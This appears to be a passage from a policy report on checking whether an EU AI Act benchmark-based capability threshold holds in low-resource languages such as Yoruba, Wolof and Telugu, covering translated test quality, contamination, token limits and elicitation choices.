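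The result is also sensitive to the prompting difference. MMLU-ProX uses the same prompts in both languages, and DeepSeek-V3 falls from 79.6 percent in English to 47.7 percent in Yoruba, a drop of 31.9 points. Subtracting that drop from the model's JRC result, instead of replacing one study's score with the other's, brings the total down to 1.00, almost exactly at the threshold.

A proper calculation would need all four tests in Yoruba, and MMLU-ProX covers only one. This stress test assumes that every model loses the same number of points on all four. Each point lost lowers the total by 0.1015. A loss of 10 points would leave four of the eight models above the line, and a loss of about 21 points would put every model in the JRC table below it, including o3-mini. Actual losses would probably differ between tests. Equations and program code look the same whatever language surrounds them, so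 scores on MATH-level-5 and HumanEval might fall less than scores on exam questions.

To compare Yoruba with English, a regulator has to put the Yoruba scores into the existing formula, keeping the means and weights from the English table. Running the PCA again on Yoruba results for many models would hide the language gap, because standardizing subtracts the mean of each test. An average model would then score 0 in both languages, even if it answered half as many questions correctly in Yoruba.

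New means and weights make sense only for comparing models with one another in Yoruba. This comparison follows the alternative reading of Recital 111, in which a powerful model is one near the frontier for models in the same language. The reference model's score would then also have to come from that language. On MMLU-ProX, GPT-4o scores 24.3 percent in Wolof, and eight of the other 14 models do better, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 28.5 percent. A threshold set at GPT-4o's score would classify Llama 3.3 70B as powerful even though it gets more than 70 percent of the questions wrong, whereas no model reaches the fixed cutoff of 65 percent in Wolof.

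### Whether the order of models stays the same

Models lose very different numbers of points in Wolof, so a regulator cannot keep the English ranking and just lower the cutoff. On MMLU-ProX, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 score within 0.3 points of one another in English, but 43.2, 47.3 and 58.6 percent in Wolof. The four best models in English rank in the reverse order among themselves in Wolof. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3, run in its reasoning mode, ranks first in English and Telugu but sixth in Zulu.

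The table shows how many pairs of models rank in the opposite order in another language than in English. Counting pairs gives a fairer picture than picking out striking cases. The comparison excludes GPT-4o, whose English score is doubtful, leaving 14 models and 90 pairs with different English scores.

| Language | Pairs in the opposite order from English, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| French | 9 |
| Telugu | 12 |
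| Zulu | 16 |
| Yoruba | 17 |
| Wolof | 17 |

The English ranking therefore orders about four in five pairs of models correctly even in Wolof, so it is a reasonable way to choose which models to test first in that language. Much of that agreement comes from pairs in which one model is far weaker than the other in every language. English scores poorly predict the order of the leading models, which are the ones a threshold has to separate.

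Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable their ranking is by adding random noise to the scores, leaving out benchmarks and leaving out models. They measured the changes with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.91, and leaving out any one benchmark gave 0.91 to 0.93. For the 14 models on MMLU-ProX, tau is 0.80 between English and French and 0.62 between English and Yoruba. These figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones because they come from a single test and fewer models. The JRC checks also do not cover a change of language. Their noise averages zero and affects all models alike, whereas switching to Yoruba lowers every model's score, some by 20 points and others by more than 50.

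### Scores of newer models

The models in both studies are now old. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, has newer results by language for models from three developers. Anthropic used Global MMLU, a 42-language version of MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The fifth column gives the average for the 12 languages that Anthropic classes as low-resource, and the last column gives the largest language gap among all 42.

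| Model | English | Yoruba | Igbo | Low-resource average | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.1 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 81.3 | 19.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 76.7 | 83.8 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 85.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.1 | 82.4 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4 | 86.2 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 8.2 |

The five models score within 1.5 points of one another in English, but their scores span 13 points in Yoruba. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro have the same English score, but GPT-5.2 Pro scores 9.2 points higher in Yoruba. Claude Opus 4.6 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro in English and slightly behind it on the low-resource average. Some of these differences may come from the models' different reasoning settings. Sonnet 4.5 in particular had a tight limit on how much it could write before answering.

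The models' scores in Telugu are much closer to their English scores than their Yoruba scores are. On MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, the five models scored between 1.9 and 3.0 points lower in Telugu than in English. "Low-resource" therefore covers both languages in which these models are nearly as good as in English and languages in which they make two to four times as many mistakes. Anthropic puts Telugu in its middle group.

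This evidence does not establish that a current model would pass the JRC's screen in Yoruba. Global MMLU questions are easier than those in MMLU-Pro and have four options, so guessing alone gives 25 percent, compared with about 10 percent on MMLU-Pro. A score of 80 percent on Global MMLU is therefore little indication of whether a model would reach 65 percent on MMLU-Pro. Global MMLU also leaves out Wolof and Zulu, so these figures give a regulator in Senegal no direct evidence about Wolof, the country's most widely spoken language.

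Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, gives only averages across languages. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0 percent across the 42 languages of Global MMLU, compared with 93.6 for Claude Fable 5, 92.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 89.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On MILU it averaged 93.0 percent across 11 languages.

Fable 5.1 has almost certainly improved on Opus 4.6 in the low-resource languages of Global MMLU, as well as overall. In February, Opus 4.6 averaged 90.1 percent overall and 85.5 percent in the 12 low-resource languages. If Fable 5.1 were no better in those 12, it would have to average 97.4 percent in the other 30 to reach its overall average of 94.0. That would be a gain of more than five points in languages where Opus 4.6 already averaged above 90.

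The average doesn't rule out a bad result in any one language. If a model scored 94.5 percent on average in 41 languages and 73.5 percent in Yoruba, its average across all 42 would still be 94.0 percent. A regulator should therefore ask Anthropic for the separate scores, which the company must have to calculate the average.

The first nine chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover topics from harmful requests and health to alignment and monitoring, but none has a section on performance in different languages. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) groups its assessments of dangerous capabilities under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Those categories may well matter more for catastrophic risk than exam scores do, but a regulator cannot learn from them how well the model works in Yoruba.

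### What saturated tests hide

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. In the JRC study, a benchmark counts as saturated if the top three models are within one percentage point of the ceiling, which the regulator can set below 100 percent because some questions have wrong answer keys. The study's basket of benchmarks has quickly become dated. The best GPQA-diamond score in the JRC table was 71.7 percent, whereas GPT-6 Astra scores 96 percent, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Astra With Major Advances In AI And Coding* (2026). With that score, a model needs a weighted average of only about 45 percent on the other three benchmarks to pass the GPT-4o threshold.

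A saturated benchmark makes the language gap look smaller because English scores have little room to rise. On Global MMLU, Gemini 3 Pro gives about 17 correct answers for every wrong one in English and about 6.2 in Yoruba. The gap is only 8.2 points, but the odds of a correct answer are about 2.7 times as high in English. If the same ratio held on a harder test where the model scored 60 percent in English (1.5 correct answers for every wrong one), it would score about 36 percent in Yoruba, a gap of 24 points.

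The assumption that the ratio stays the same may be wrong. A harder test might depend more on reasoning, which could carry over between languages better than facts do, or it might use rarer vocabulary and make the ratio worse. Finding out would require a hard test in Yoruba.

Some evidence comes from languages with far more data. In *The Future is Multilingual*, the AI data company Scale reports how models did on its set of more than 1,000 questions, which native speakers wrote in French, Spanish and Chinese. The best model, a version of OpenAI's o3-pro, got 49 percent right. The scores are low partly because Scale kept only questions that at least three of five leading models had failed.

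Native speakers translated the mathematics and cultural reasoning questions into English. The models did substantially better on the mathematics in English, while their average score on cultural reasoning barely changed. Scale had selected questions that models failed, and some of those failures were bad luck, so the models would probably improve somewhat on a second attempt in any language. But Scale selected the cultural questions in the same way, without a similar improvement, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain in mathematics. These models were weaker at hard mathematics in French, Spanish or Chinese than in English, even though tests such as Global MMLU show gaps of only a point or two for languages like these.

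### Raising the line

For the best models, language may now make almost no difference to whether they pass the GPT-4o line. A model that scored 95 percent in English on all four JRC tests would have a total of 4.39. Its score on every test could drop by 33 points before its total fell to 0.99. No language gap in Anthropic's table is close to that large, though the gaps might be larger on the JRC tests, which are harder.

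The legal standard changes as the most advanced models improve, so Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. They already considered GPT-4o out of date by July 2025 and named OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic reference models.

Raising the threshold reduces the margin by which the best models pass. The JRC table includes o1-preview, an early version of o1, with a total of 2.79. If it were the reference model, only o3-mini would remain above the threshold, and a uniform loss of about 3 points, rather than 21, would bring it below. The same would happen with current models. Suppose the regulator chooses a reference model that scores 90 percent on all four tests, for a total of 3.89. The model with 95 percent then has a margin of 5 points. It would fall below the threshold in a language where it scored 8.2 points lower, which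 is the smallest of the worst-case gaps in Anthropic's table.

A model stays above the threshold in a second language only if its language gap, as a weighted average across the tests, is smaller than its margin in English. Better training can narrow the gap, but the margin stays small because the threshold rises as models improve. When the regulator also replaces saturated tests with harder ones, as the JRC study recommends, the gap in percentage points may grow again. The regulator therefore has to repeat the check in Yoruba at every six-monthly update, using the new tests and the new reference model.

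## Choosing the languages and writing the test questions

A regulator that repeats the benchmark check in Yoruba at every update needs a Yoruba version of each new test, which usually doesn't exist. Few people know both the language and the subject, so the regulator first has to decide which languages those people should work on.

### Choosing the languages

The most specific published advice is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum is an association of leading AI developers, and its July brief concerns tests for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Since nobody can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers of coverage:

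- full evaluation in a few high-priority languages, which evaluators choose by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, language family, script and available resources
- basic evaluation in additional languages
- a minimum safety check, along with research funding, for low-resource languages

The Forum wants broader language coverage for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) because an attacker can use any language, including one with few ordinary users.

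These tiers make sense for a company deciding how to protect its products. But if low-resource languages get only a safety check, nobody learns whether a capability threshold holds in them. To find out, a regulator has to move at least one low-resource language to the top tier.

Results in one language are some guide to results in related languages. *Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2024) tested models in 11 African languages and found that performance correlated most strongly among seven Bantu languages and Igbo. Of the African languages, Amharic and Bambara correlated least with the others. A test in one Bantu language can therefore substitute for tests in several when money is short, but Amharic and Bambara need their own tests.

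Script matters too, since many people in India type their languages in Latin letters. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat (2026) gave a model further training on Malayalam in its own script. The model scored 64 percent on the Malayalam version of the MILU exam questions, but only 47 percent when the Malayalam was in Latin letters.

Suppose an Indian regulator can afford three full tests and a few short ones. One reasonable sample of languages is below, with speaker numbers from India's 2011 census.

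| Language | Speakers | Family | Script | Reason for including it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528 million | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | comparison language with much more text | full |
| Telugu | 81 million | Dravidian | Telugu | large low-resource language that Indian developers train models for | full, plus a short one in Latin letters |
| Santali | 7 million | Austroasiatic | Ol Chiki | very little digital text | full |
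| Urdu | 51 million | Indo-Aryan | Perso-Arabic | close to Hindi in everyday speech but not in script | basic |
| Manipuri | 2 million | Tibeto-Burman | Meitei Mayek | a fourth language family | safety check |

The five languages include Santali instead of Bengali, even though Bengali has more speakers. Models probably do much better in Bengali, so a good result there would be little evidence about Santali. All five languages should get the safety check, because it concerns Claim C, that safeguards adequate in English are adequate in the other language.

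### Three ways to get questions

The regulator can have a language model translate an English test and check the result, pay professional translators, or collect and write questions in the language itself. Translation produces a parallel benchmark, so the regulator can compare the scores with English ones and apply a fixed cutoff such as 65 percent. Locally written questions are closer to what people in the country need a model for. However, if a model scores 60 percent on a Telugu exam and 80 percent on an unrelated English one, the Telugu exam may be harder.

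Alhanai and colleagues published unusually detailed costs for human translation into eight African languages. A translation firm took 15 days to translate three medical sections of MMLU, with 688 questions, and charged $11,232, or about $2 per question per language. For Winogrande, a set of 3,674 short sentence puzzles, the researchers hired freelancers to translate, other freelancers to correct the translations, and two evaluators per language to judge the final versions. This cost about $29,000, or $1 per puzzle per language. The correctors changed 4.9 percent of the puzzles in Sesotho but 65.3 percent in Shona, so paying a human translator does not guarantee a usable text. After the corrections, both evaluators called the translation completely wrong in only 0.2 percent of cases.

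Machine translation is much cheaper. Xuan and colleagues put the total cost of MMLU-ProX at nearly $80,000, which includes running models on the finished test. That is about 24 cents per translated question, with 11,829 questions in each of 28 languages besides English.

| Method | Comparability with English | Realism | Cost per question and language | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation with checks | high, if the translation is right | low in subjects tied to one country | about $0.24 (MMLU-ProX) | days, plus time for human review |
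| Professional translation | high, if the translation is right | low in subjects tied to one country | about $1 to $2 (Alhanai and colleagues) | two to four weeks |
| Local exams or new questions | low, unless there is an English version | high | mostly experts' time | fast if exams exist, slow if experts write from scratch |

### The making of MMLU-ProX

Xuan and colleagues first cleaned up the English questions so that errors would not spread to every language. Four specialists spent about 20 hours removing duplicates, repairing run-together words and fixing answer options that did not match their questions.

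Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 then translated each question together with its options, with instructions to leave formulas, program code and currency symbols unchanged and to use the same term for the same thing throughout. In a second pass, it compared its translation with the English and listed problems, and in a third it revised the translation to address them. OpenAI's o3 then checked the Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof translations for serious discrepancies, and GPT-4.1 checked the rest. People reviewed the questions these models flagged.

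Finally, professional translators checked a sample in 15 languages. They rated 20 questions from each of 14 subjects, or 280 per language, for accuracy, fluency and completeness on a scale from 1 to 5. Two native speakers rated each question. If both scored a subject below 3 on any criterion, the team retranslated the whole subject in that language. This happened once, with law in Yoruba. The checks took more than 400 hours, or about three minutes per question for each rater.

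This is more checking than most translated tests get, but it could still miss many errors. Thirteen of the 28 translated languages had no expert ratings. In the other 15, experts rated a sample of 2.4 percent of the questions. Twenty questions per subject can show that a translation is generally bad, as in Yoruba law, but even if all 20 are perfect, up to 14 percent of the questions in that subject could still be faulty (at 95 percent confidence).

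Average ratings are also hard to interpret, because the same average can describe cases that are very different for a threshold. Accuracy ratings averaged 4.60 in Telugu, 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. The Yoruba average could mean that nearly every question has a small flaw that affects no answer or, at the extreme, that three-quarters of the questions are perfect and almost a quarter are badly wrong.

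Using human translators throughout might not have helped. When Xuan and colleagues had native speakers translate the sample into Japanese, their translations scored 4.24 for accuracy, compared with 4.60 for the model's. The human translators had trouble with specialized content from so many fields. But models have plenty of Japanese text to learn from, and the result may well be different in Wolof.

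### Errors that change the answer

A fluent translation can still make a test question invalid. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found several ways this happens when a model translates school science questions with only general instructions. The model can weaken or drop the word "except", which reverses the correct answer. It can translate "observation", "prediction" and "hypothesis" as the same everyday word. If a genetics question offers the options RR, Rr and rr, converting them to an Indian script makes them identical, because Indian scripts have no capital letters.

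They then wrote separate instructions for each benchmark and added an automatic judge, which scored each translation and sent weak ones back for correction. Native speakers reviewed every translation that still failed and a random 20 percent of those that passed. Of the passing translations they checked, they judged only 73.1 percent valid. The share of valid translations was 95.9 percent in Nepali but 46.6 percent in Tamil and 49.2 percent in Urdu, so a regulator can't assume that a method that works in one language will work in a neighboring one.

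Human review is often missing where translation is hardest. *BabelArena* (2026), a test of AI agents in 23 languages, audited 200 texts per language. Human experts rated the seven high-resource languages, while a GPT-5.6 model rated the other 16. The average rating fell from 4.28 in high-resource languages to 3.91 in low-resource ones, but the size of the drop is unreliable because the two averages came from different judges.

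*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how translation errors affect scores. The researchers studied English tests that DeepL, a translation service, had translated into 20 EU languages. In one Danish question, a car's stopping distance became its stopping time, and in a Slovenian one, feet became meters, so the calculation no longer worked. The researchers had models mark the translation errors, then compared eight other models' answers to questions with and without errors, controlling for whether each model had solved the English original. The chance of a correct answer was 6 to 8 percentage points lower when the question contained a translation error. When GPT-5.2 marked the errors, 63 percent of the translated answers were to questions with at least one error, which implies an overall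 loss of about 4.3 points.

The models' ranking hardly changed when Thellmann and colleagues estimated scores without the translation errors. That is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which model is best in Slovenian, but a regulator with a fixed cutoff needs accurate scores. A model that would score 68 percent on an accurate translation could score 64 on a flawed one and miss a 65 percent cutoff. The study is correlational, and the errors GPT-5.2 marked only partly matched those marked by professional translators. It also covers only official EU languages, and the loss could easily be larger in Yoruba or Wolof.

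Translation can penalize some models more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a Greek mathematics test in which a commercial model translated most of the questions and humans translated 250. The test compared a base model with versions trained further on text from the same commercial model family. The base model scored 95.6 percent on the human translations and 90.7 on the machine translations, while one of the retrained versions scored 94.0 on the human translations and 95.1 on the machine translations. The retrained version had probably learned the commercial model's style of Greek.

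Without the 250 human-translated questions, the researchers would have concluded that retraining had made the model better at mathematics. Claude translated MMLU-ProX, so a regulator who runs it on Anthropic's models, or on models that learned from their output, should consider the same possibility.

### Questions without a local counterpart

A question about American law is still about American law after a perfect translation. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how common such questions are in MMLU. They took 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects and had at least three people label each one. By majority vote, 28 percent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Such questions made up 68 percent of those in the humanities but only about 3 percent of those in science, technology and mathematics. Of the questions that depended on geography,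 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5 percent of the culture labels and African cultures for 1.1 percent.

The language gap is still meaningful, because a model that knows American law in English but can't use that knowledge in Yoruba has a real weakness. But the score is poor evidence of how useful the model would be to a court in Lagos. The choice of questions also affects comparisons between models. When 14 models were ranked on culture-dependent questions alone, their order differed more from the overall ranking than when they were ranked on the other questions.

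Everyday material has the same problem. Evaluators working for Alhanai and colleagues judged 20.6 percent of the translated Winogrande puzzles culturally inappropriate, meaning that at least one evaluator did not find the sentence typical for native speakers. In one puzzle, for example, the reader must work out which of two women bought a ticket to a jazz concert. GPT-4o scored 3.3 points higher on the appropriate puzzles than on the others, averaged over 11 languages.

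Global MMLU is also weak as a basis for comparing languages because its questions were not translated the same way in each one. Professionals translated or edited the questions in 14 languages, volunteers contributed translations in 11, and 16 have only machine translation. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) adds that the method ignored context, which can cause inconsistencies and grammatical errors, especially in lower-resource languages. When Anthropic's models score differently in Yoruba and Igbo on this test, part of the difference may therefore come from the translations.

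### Local exams

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of local questions, with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, including 32 from Africa and 14 from India. Its predecessor, *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), covered 44 languages. The questions come from school and university exams and from tests for professional certificates and licenses, such as driving tests. The team treats the same language in two countries separately because some answers, such as the voting age, depend on the country.

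GPT-5.5 sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they require, and its labels matched human labels for 76 percent of a sample. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over languages. The middle three columns are for questions in the original language. "Documented" facts about a region also appear in English reference works, while "local" facts, such as those about folk practices or traditional instruments, appear mainly in the region's own sources.

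| Model | No regional knowledge | Documented facts | Local facts | All, original language | All, English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7 | 65.4 | 45.3 | 54.5 | 59.2 |

The models did much worse on local facts than on documented ones, a weakness that a translated American exam could not reveal. Surprisingly, the three strongest models did better in the original languages than in English. On MMLU-ProX, where the originals are in English, most models do better in English. The strong models score lower on the translated version in both cases, so translation itself may account for some of the language gap. It can't explain the whole gap, because Llama 3.1 70B does better in English even when English is the translation.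 Some local facts may also be easier for a model to recall in the language it learned them in.

A regulator can look for this effect by translating questions in both directions. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) translates some mathematics questions from Korean to English and others from English to Korean. If a pattern appears in only one direction, translation is a likely cause.

Questions from real exams can still be flawed. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited MILU, which draws on Indian exams, they removed more than 3,500 questions. Most of these were incomplete, and 480 referred to a missing figure or passage. The three models they tested on both versions scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the cleaned version.

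Native speakers can also write a question in two languages from the start, which keeps it locally relevant and comparable across languages. Native speakers created the 7,500 question-answer pairs of *Afri-MCQA* (2026) this way, in 15 African languages and English. The benchmark tests cultural knowledge, so it can't replace a hard science exam.

African researchers have built other tests that a regulator could use. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the research community Masakhane led the human translation of three tests into 17 African languages for IrokoBench. It also assembled 22 datasets in 64 languages for AfroBench, and many of these datasets were adapted from English. Both projects relied on computing credits or access programs from companies such as OpenAI and Google. A regulator that depends on these tests would do well to fund their upkeep, so that the upkeep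 doesn't depend on the developers whose models are being tested.

### Leakage from the English originals

Anyone can download MMLU-Pro with its answers, so a developer may have trained on it, deliberately or not. A model that has memorized the English questions can recognize them when they are translated into Yoruba. The Frontier Model Forum calls this indirect contamination. Because most multilingual tests are translations of older English ones, the Forum considers it likely wherever the English original has leaked.

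Leaked test questions can make the gap between languages look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a model scores 90 percent in English and 70 percent in Yoruba on the public questions, but 82 and 68 percent on new questions of the same difficulty. Memorization has added 8 points in English and 2 in Yoruba, so the public test shows a gap of 20 points instead of 14. If what the model memorized in English helped it equally in Yoruba, the gap would be correct, but both scores would be too high, and the model might pass a cutoff that it should fail.

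Searching the training text for the questions is not enough, because a search for exact wording cannot find translated or reworded copies, and outsiders rarely have a developer's real training data. *Understand, Solve and Translate* reports finding no exact matches for its Korean exam questions in a large Korean web collection, perhaps because the questions had come from downloaded documents instead of ordinary web pages. Researchers can measure the effect of copied questions on models that they train themselves. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) mixes known amounts of Arabic-translated test questions into the training data and then tests the models in English.

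New, private questions are a better safeguard. About 78 percent of the questions in INCLUDE-2.0 were previously unpublished, but the collection is now public, so this advantage will fade as developers train new models. The Frontier Model Forum recommends protecting test sets and replacing them regularly. It also warns that sensitive questions can leak through translators, translation software and annotation platforms. If a regulator uses a developer's online model to translate a secret test, the developer receives the questions.

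### Checks to demand

Before relying on a score in another language, a regulator can ask whoever made the test for:

- the origin of each question, the person or model that translated it, and any support from AI companies
- a review by two native speakers, with help from a subject expert, of a random sample in every language, including a count of questions whose correct answer changed
- at least 250 questions that people translated without a model's help, with separate scores
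- separate scores for questions that depend on a culture or region
- scores on new, private questions in both languages, which the test's makers replace at each update of the threshold

If money is short, the review by native speakers should come first. If they find no faulty question in a random sample of 300, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the questions are faulty. Reviewing the sample takes about 30 hours of work per language at the pace of the MMLU-ProX reviewers. MMLU-ProX also has a short version with 658 questions, and models' scores on it differ from their scores on the full test by 1.14 points on average. Two people could review the whole short version in about 66 hours and correct every error they find.

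## Getting the model's best performance in the language

An accurate Yoruba test can still give a misleading score if the evaluator runs it badly. Elicitation means choosing the prompts, tools and working space that draw out a model's best performance, and it sometimes matters more than the language. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the same 25 questions from the international PISA school tests in 43 languages, five times each. The model averaged 78.9 percent with its reasoning turned off and 95.7 percent at the highest reasoning setting, where it scored above 90 percent in every language.

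For each language, the evaluator has to choose:

- the language of the instructions
- the language in which the model reasons before it answers
- whether the model translates the question into English first
- the number of worked examples in the prompt
- the tools the model can use, such as a calculator or a translation service
- the token limit, which is the most text the model may write

### Running faults that look like weakness

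DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored −2.66 in the JRC trial and came 31st out of 33 models. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. It got 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro but 79.5 percent on the English version of MMLU-ProX, which has nearly the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average on MMLU-ProX, but under the JRC's staged procedure, a regulator would have stopped testing at 49.9 percent and treated it as not powerful.

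The next model in the JRC table, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, may be a similar case. It scored 2.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10 percent, but 80.5 percent on the programming tasks in HumanEval. The scoring software probably could not extract answers from most of its MMLU-Pro responses.

GPT-4o's doubtful English score on MMLU-ProX, 59.9 percent against 73.5 percent in the JRC trial, is harder to explain. Xuan and colleagues report that the model scored higher in French (66.7 percent) and Marathi (68.1 percent). It scored only 45.8 percent in Japanese, even though Japanese has plenty of text and GPT-4.1 scored 75.6 percent in it. The cause is unclear, but unreadable or unfinished answers could produce this pattern. A regulator who gets scores like these should read a sample of the raw answers before drawing any conclusion about the language.

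### Token limits

The fault that spoiled DeepSeek-R1's result is a particular risk in low-resource languages, because tokenizers use more tokens for many of them than for English. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5's tokenizer needs almost seven times as many tokens for Lao as for the same text in English, and Gemini 3 Pro's needs 2.3 times as many.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Mind the Cap*, measured what this does to scores. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 250 school mathematics problems in each of three languages. Thai text takes 2.55 times as many tokens as English with this model's tokenizer, so they compared accuracy at a limit of B tokens with accuracy at a limit 2.55 times as high:

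gain = accuracy(2.55 × B) − accuracy(B).

At 256 tokens, the model got 6.2 percent of the Thai problems right, and the higher limit added 38.9 points. At 1,024 tokens, the gain was only 0.15 points, because nearly every correct answer had appeared by then. Accuracy leveled off at 47 percent in Thai and 79 percent in German, and a token limit cannot explain that difference.

Reasoning models often write far more than 1,024 tokens. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), lowering the token limit from about 8,000 to 2,048 cut Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 62.4 to 31.9 percent, and 93.3 percent of its answers hit the lower limit. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that M-Thinker-7B averages 3,200 tokens of reasoning in the languages with the most web text and 6,600 in those with the least. A limit of 5,000 tokens would therefore probably cut off many more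 answers in low-resource languages.

An evaluator can check whether a token limit is too low without rerunning the test at each limit. Goyal and Ray let each answer run to 4,096 tokens, recorded where the final answer appeared, and calculated what the accuracy would have been at every shorter limit. Fresh runs with real limits gave nearly the same result, with a peak gain in Thai of 38.6 points compared with the calculated 38.9. They also found that mentioning a limit in the prompt can change the score. Qwen3-8B got 63.2 percent in Thai when the prompt announced 128 tokens and 58.1 percent when it announced 2,048, although the real limit was the same.

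### Direct and reachable capability

A model can have more than one legitimate score in a language, depending on the route from question to answer. Two of them matter for thresholds:

- **Direct capability** is the score when the instructions, the question, the reasoning and the answer are all in the language.
- **Reachable capability** is the best score by any ordinary route, including translation. A route is ordinary if a user could take it with widely available software and without retraining the model.

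Reachable capability is the right measure for deciding whether a model is powerful enough to need extra duties, because someone who wants help with a weapon can write in Yoruba and have the model work in English. It is also the right measure for Claim C, that safeguards adequate in English are adequate in the other language, since an attacker will use whatever route works. Claim A, that a model above the threshold is also powerful in the language, is easier to satisfy on this measure. A model that is strong in English should be weaker in Yoruba only by about as much as is lost in translation.

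Translation also works in the other direction. The imaginary Hyderabad model, which is excellent in Telugu and unremarkable in English, could help an English speaker who translates questions into Telugu and the answers back into English. A regulator testing Claim B, that a model below the line is not powerful in any language, should therefore look at the model's score in its best language.

A health ministry needs the score for the setup its nurses will use. If they type Wolof into an ordinary chat program and the model works in Wolof, the ministry needs the score for direct capability. If the ministry's own software translates in the background, the ministry should test that software. Direct capability also matters to people who want to check how a model reached its answer. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, point out that users may find a model's reasoning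 useful for oversight only if it is in their own language.

Direct capability can be hard to verify. One of mmPISA-bench's two researchers, who speaks Kazakh and Russian, noticed that Claude did part of its reasoning on Kazakh questions in Russian. An evaluator who doesn't speak the language could easily miss this, and one who can't see the reasoning has to assume the model followed the instructions.

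### Instructions, worked examples and tools

Changing only the language of the instructions can change a score substantially. In *No One Fits All*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) left Global MMLU questions in their original languages and gave the instructions in English. Accuracy rose from 45.2 to 64.4 percent in Yoruba and from 75.5 to 79.6 percent in Swahili. In Yoruba, this worked as well as translating the whole question, which gave 64.0 percent. English instructions probably led the model to reason in English too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the instruction language from that of the reasoning language. The table's caption names Llama 3.3 70B, but the numbers look much more like those for DeepSeek-V3.1 elsewhere in the paper.

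In Korean, accuracy rose from 36.7 to 86.6 percent. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the training data contained very little Korean, but a fault in how the test was run is more likely. Another Korean prompt gave 77.6 percent, and DeepSeek-V3 gets 70.7 percent in Korean on the harder MMLU-ProX. Google Translate had produced the Korean instructions, including the line about how to mark the final answer. If it translated that line badly, the scoring software could have failed to read correct answers.

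Worked examples can fix such faults because they show the model the expected format. Without examples, Qwen3-32B scored 49.5 percent in French and 69.5 in Spanish on MMLU-ProX. With five examples, it scored 68.4 and 68.7, so it was probably never much worse at French than at Spanish. GPT-4.1 passes the JRC's 65 percent screen in Telugu only with examples, scoring 65.9 percent with them and 60.3 without. Examples don't always help, though. In Urdu, GPT-4.1 scored 68.3 percent with them and 72.6 without.

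Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest giving the model a command line, Python and an editing tool for tests in which it acts as an agent. They do not require the best possible setup, since the aim is to compare models rather than find each one's maximum performance. That reasoning is weaker when comparing languages. Leaving out a translation tool may lower a model's Yoruba score by many points without affecting its English score.

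### Reasoning in English or in the question's language

Reasoning models tend to work in English whatever language the user writes in. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) controlled the language of the reasoning by starting it with a typical opening word, such as "Okay" for English. The study used 500 problems from MATH, translated into seven languages by Google Translate. MATH is also the source of the JRC's MATH-level-5 test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the study's four models.

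| Model | Question language | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Chinese | 92.4 | 90.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Telugu | 84.4 | 65.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Swahili | 67.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Chinese | 91.4 | 89.4 |
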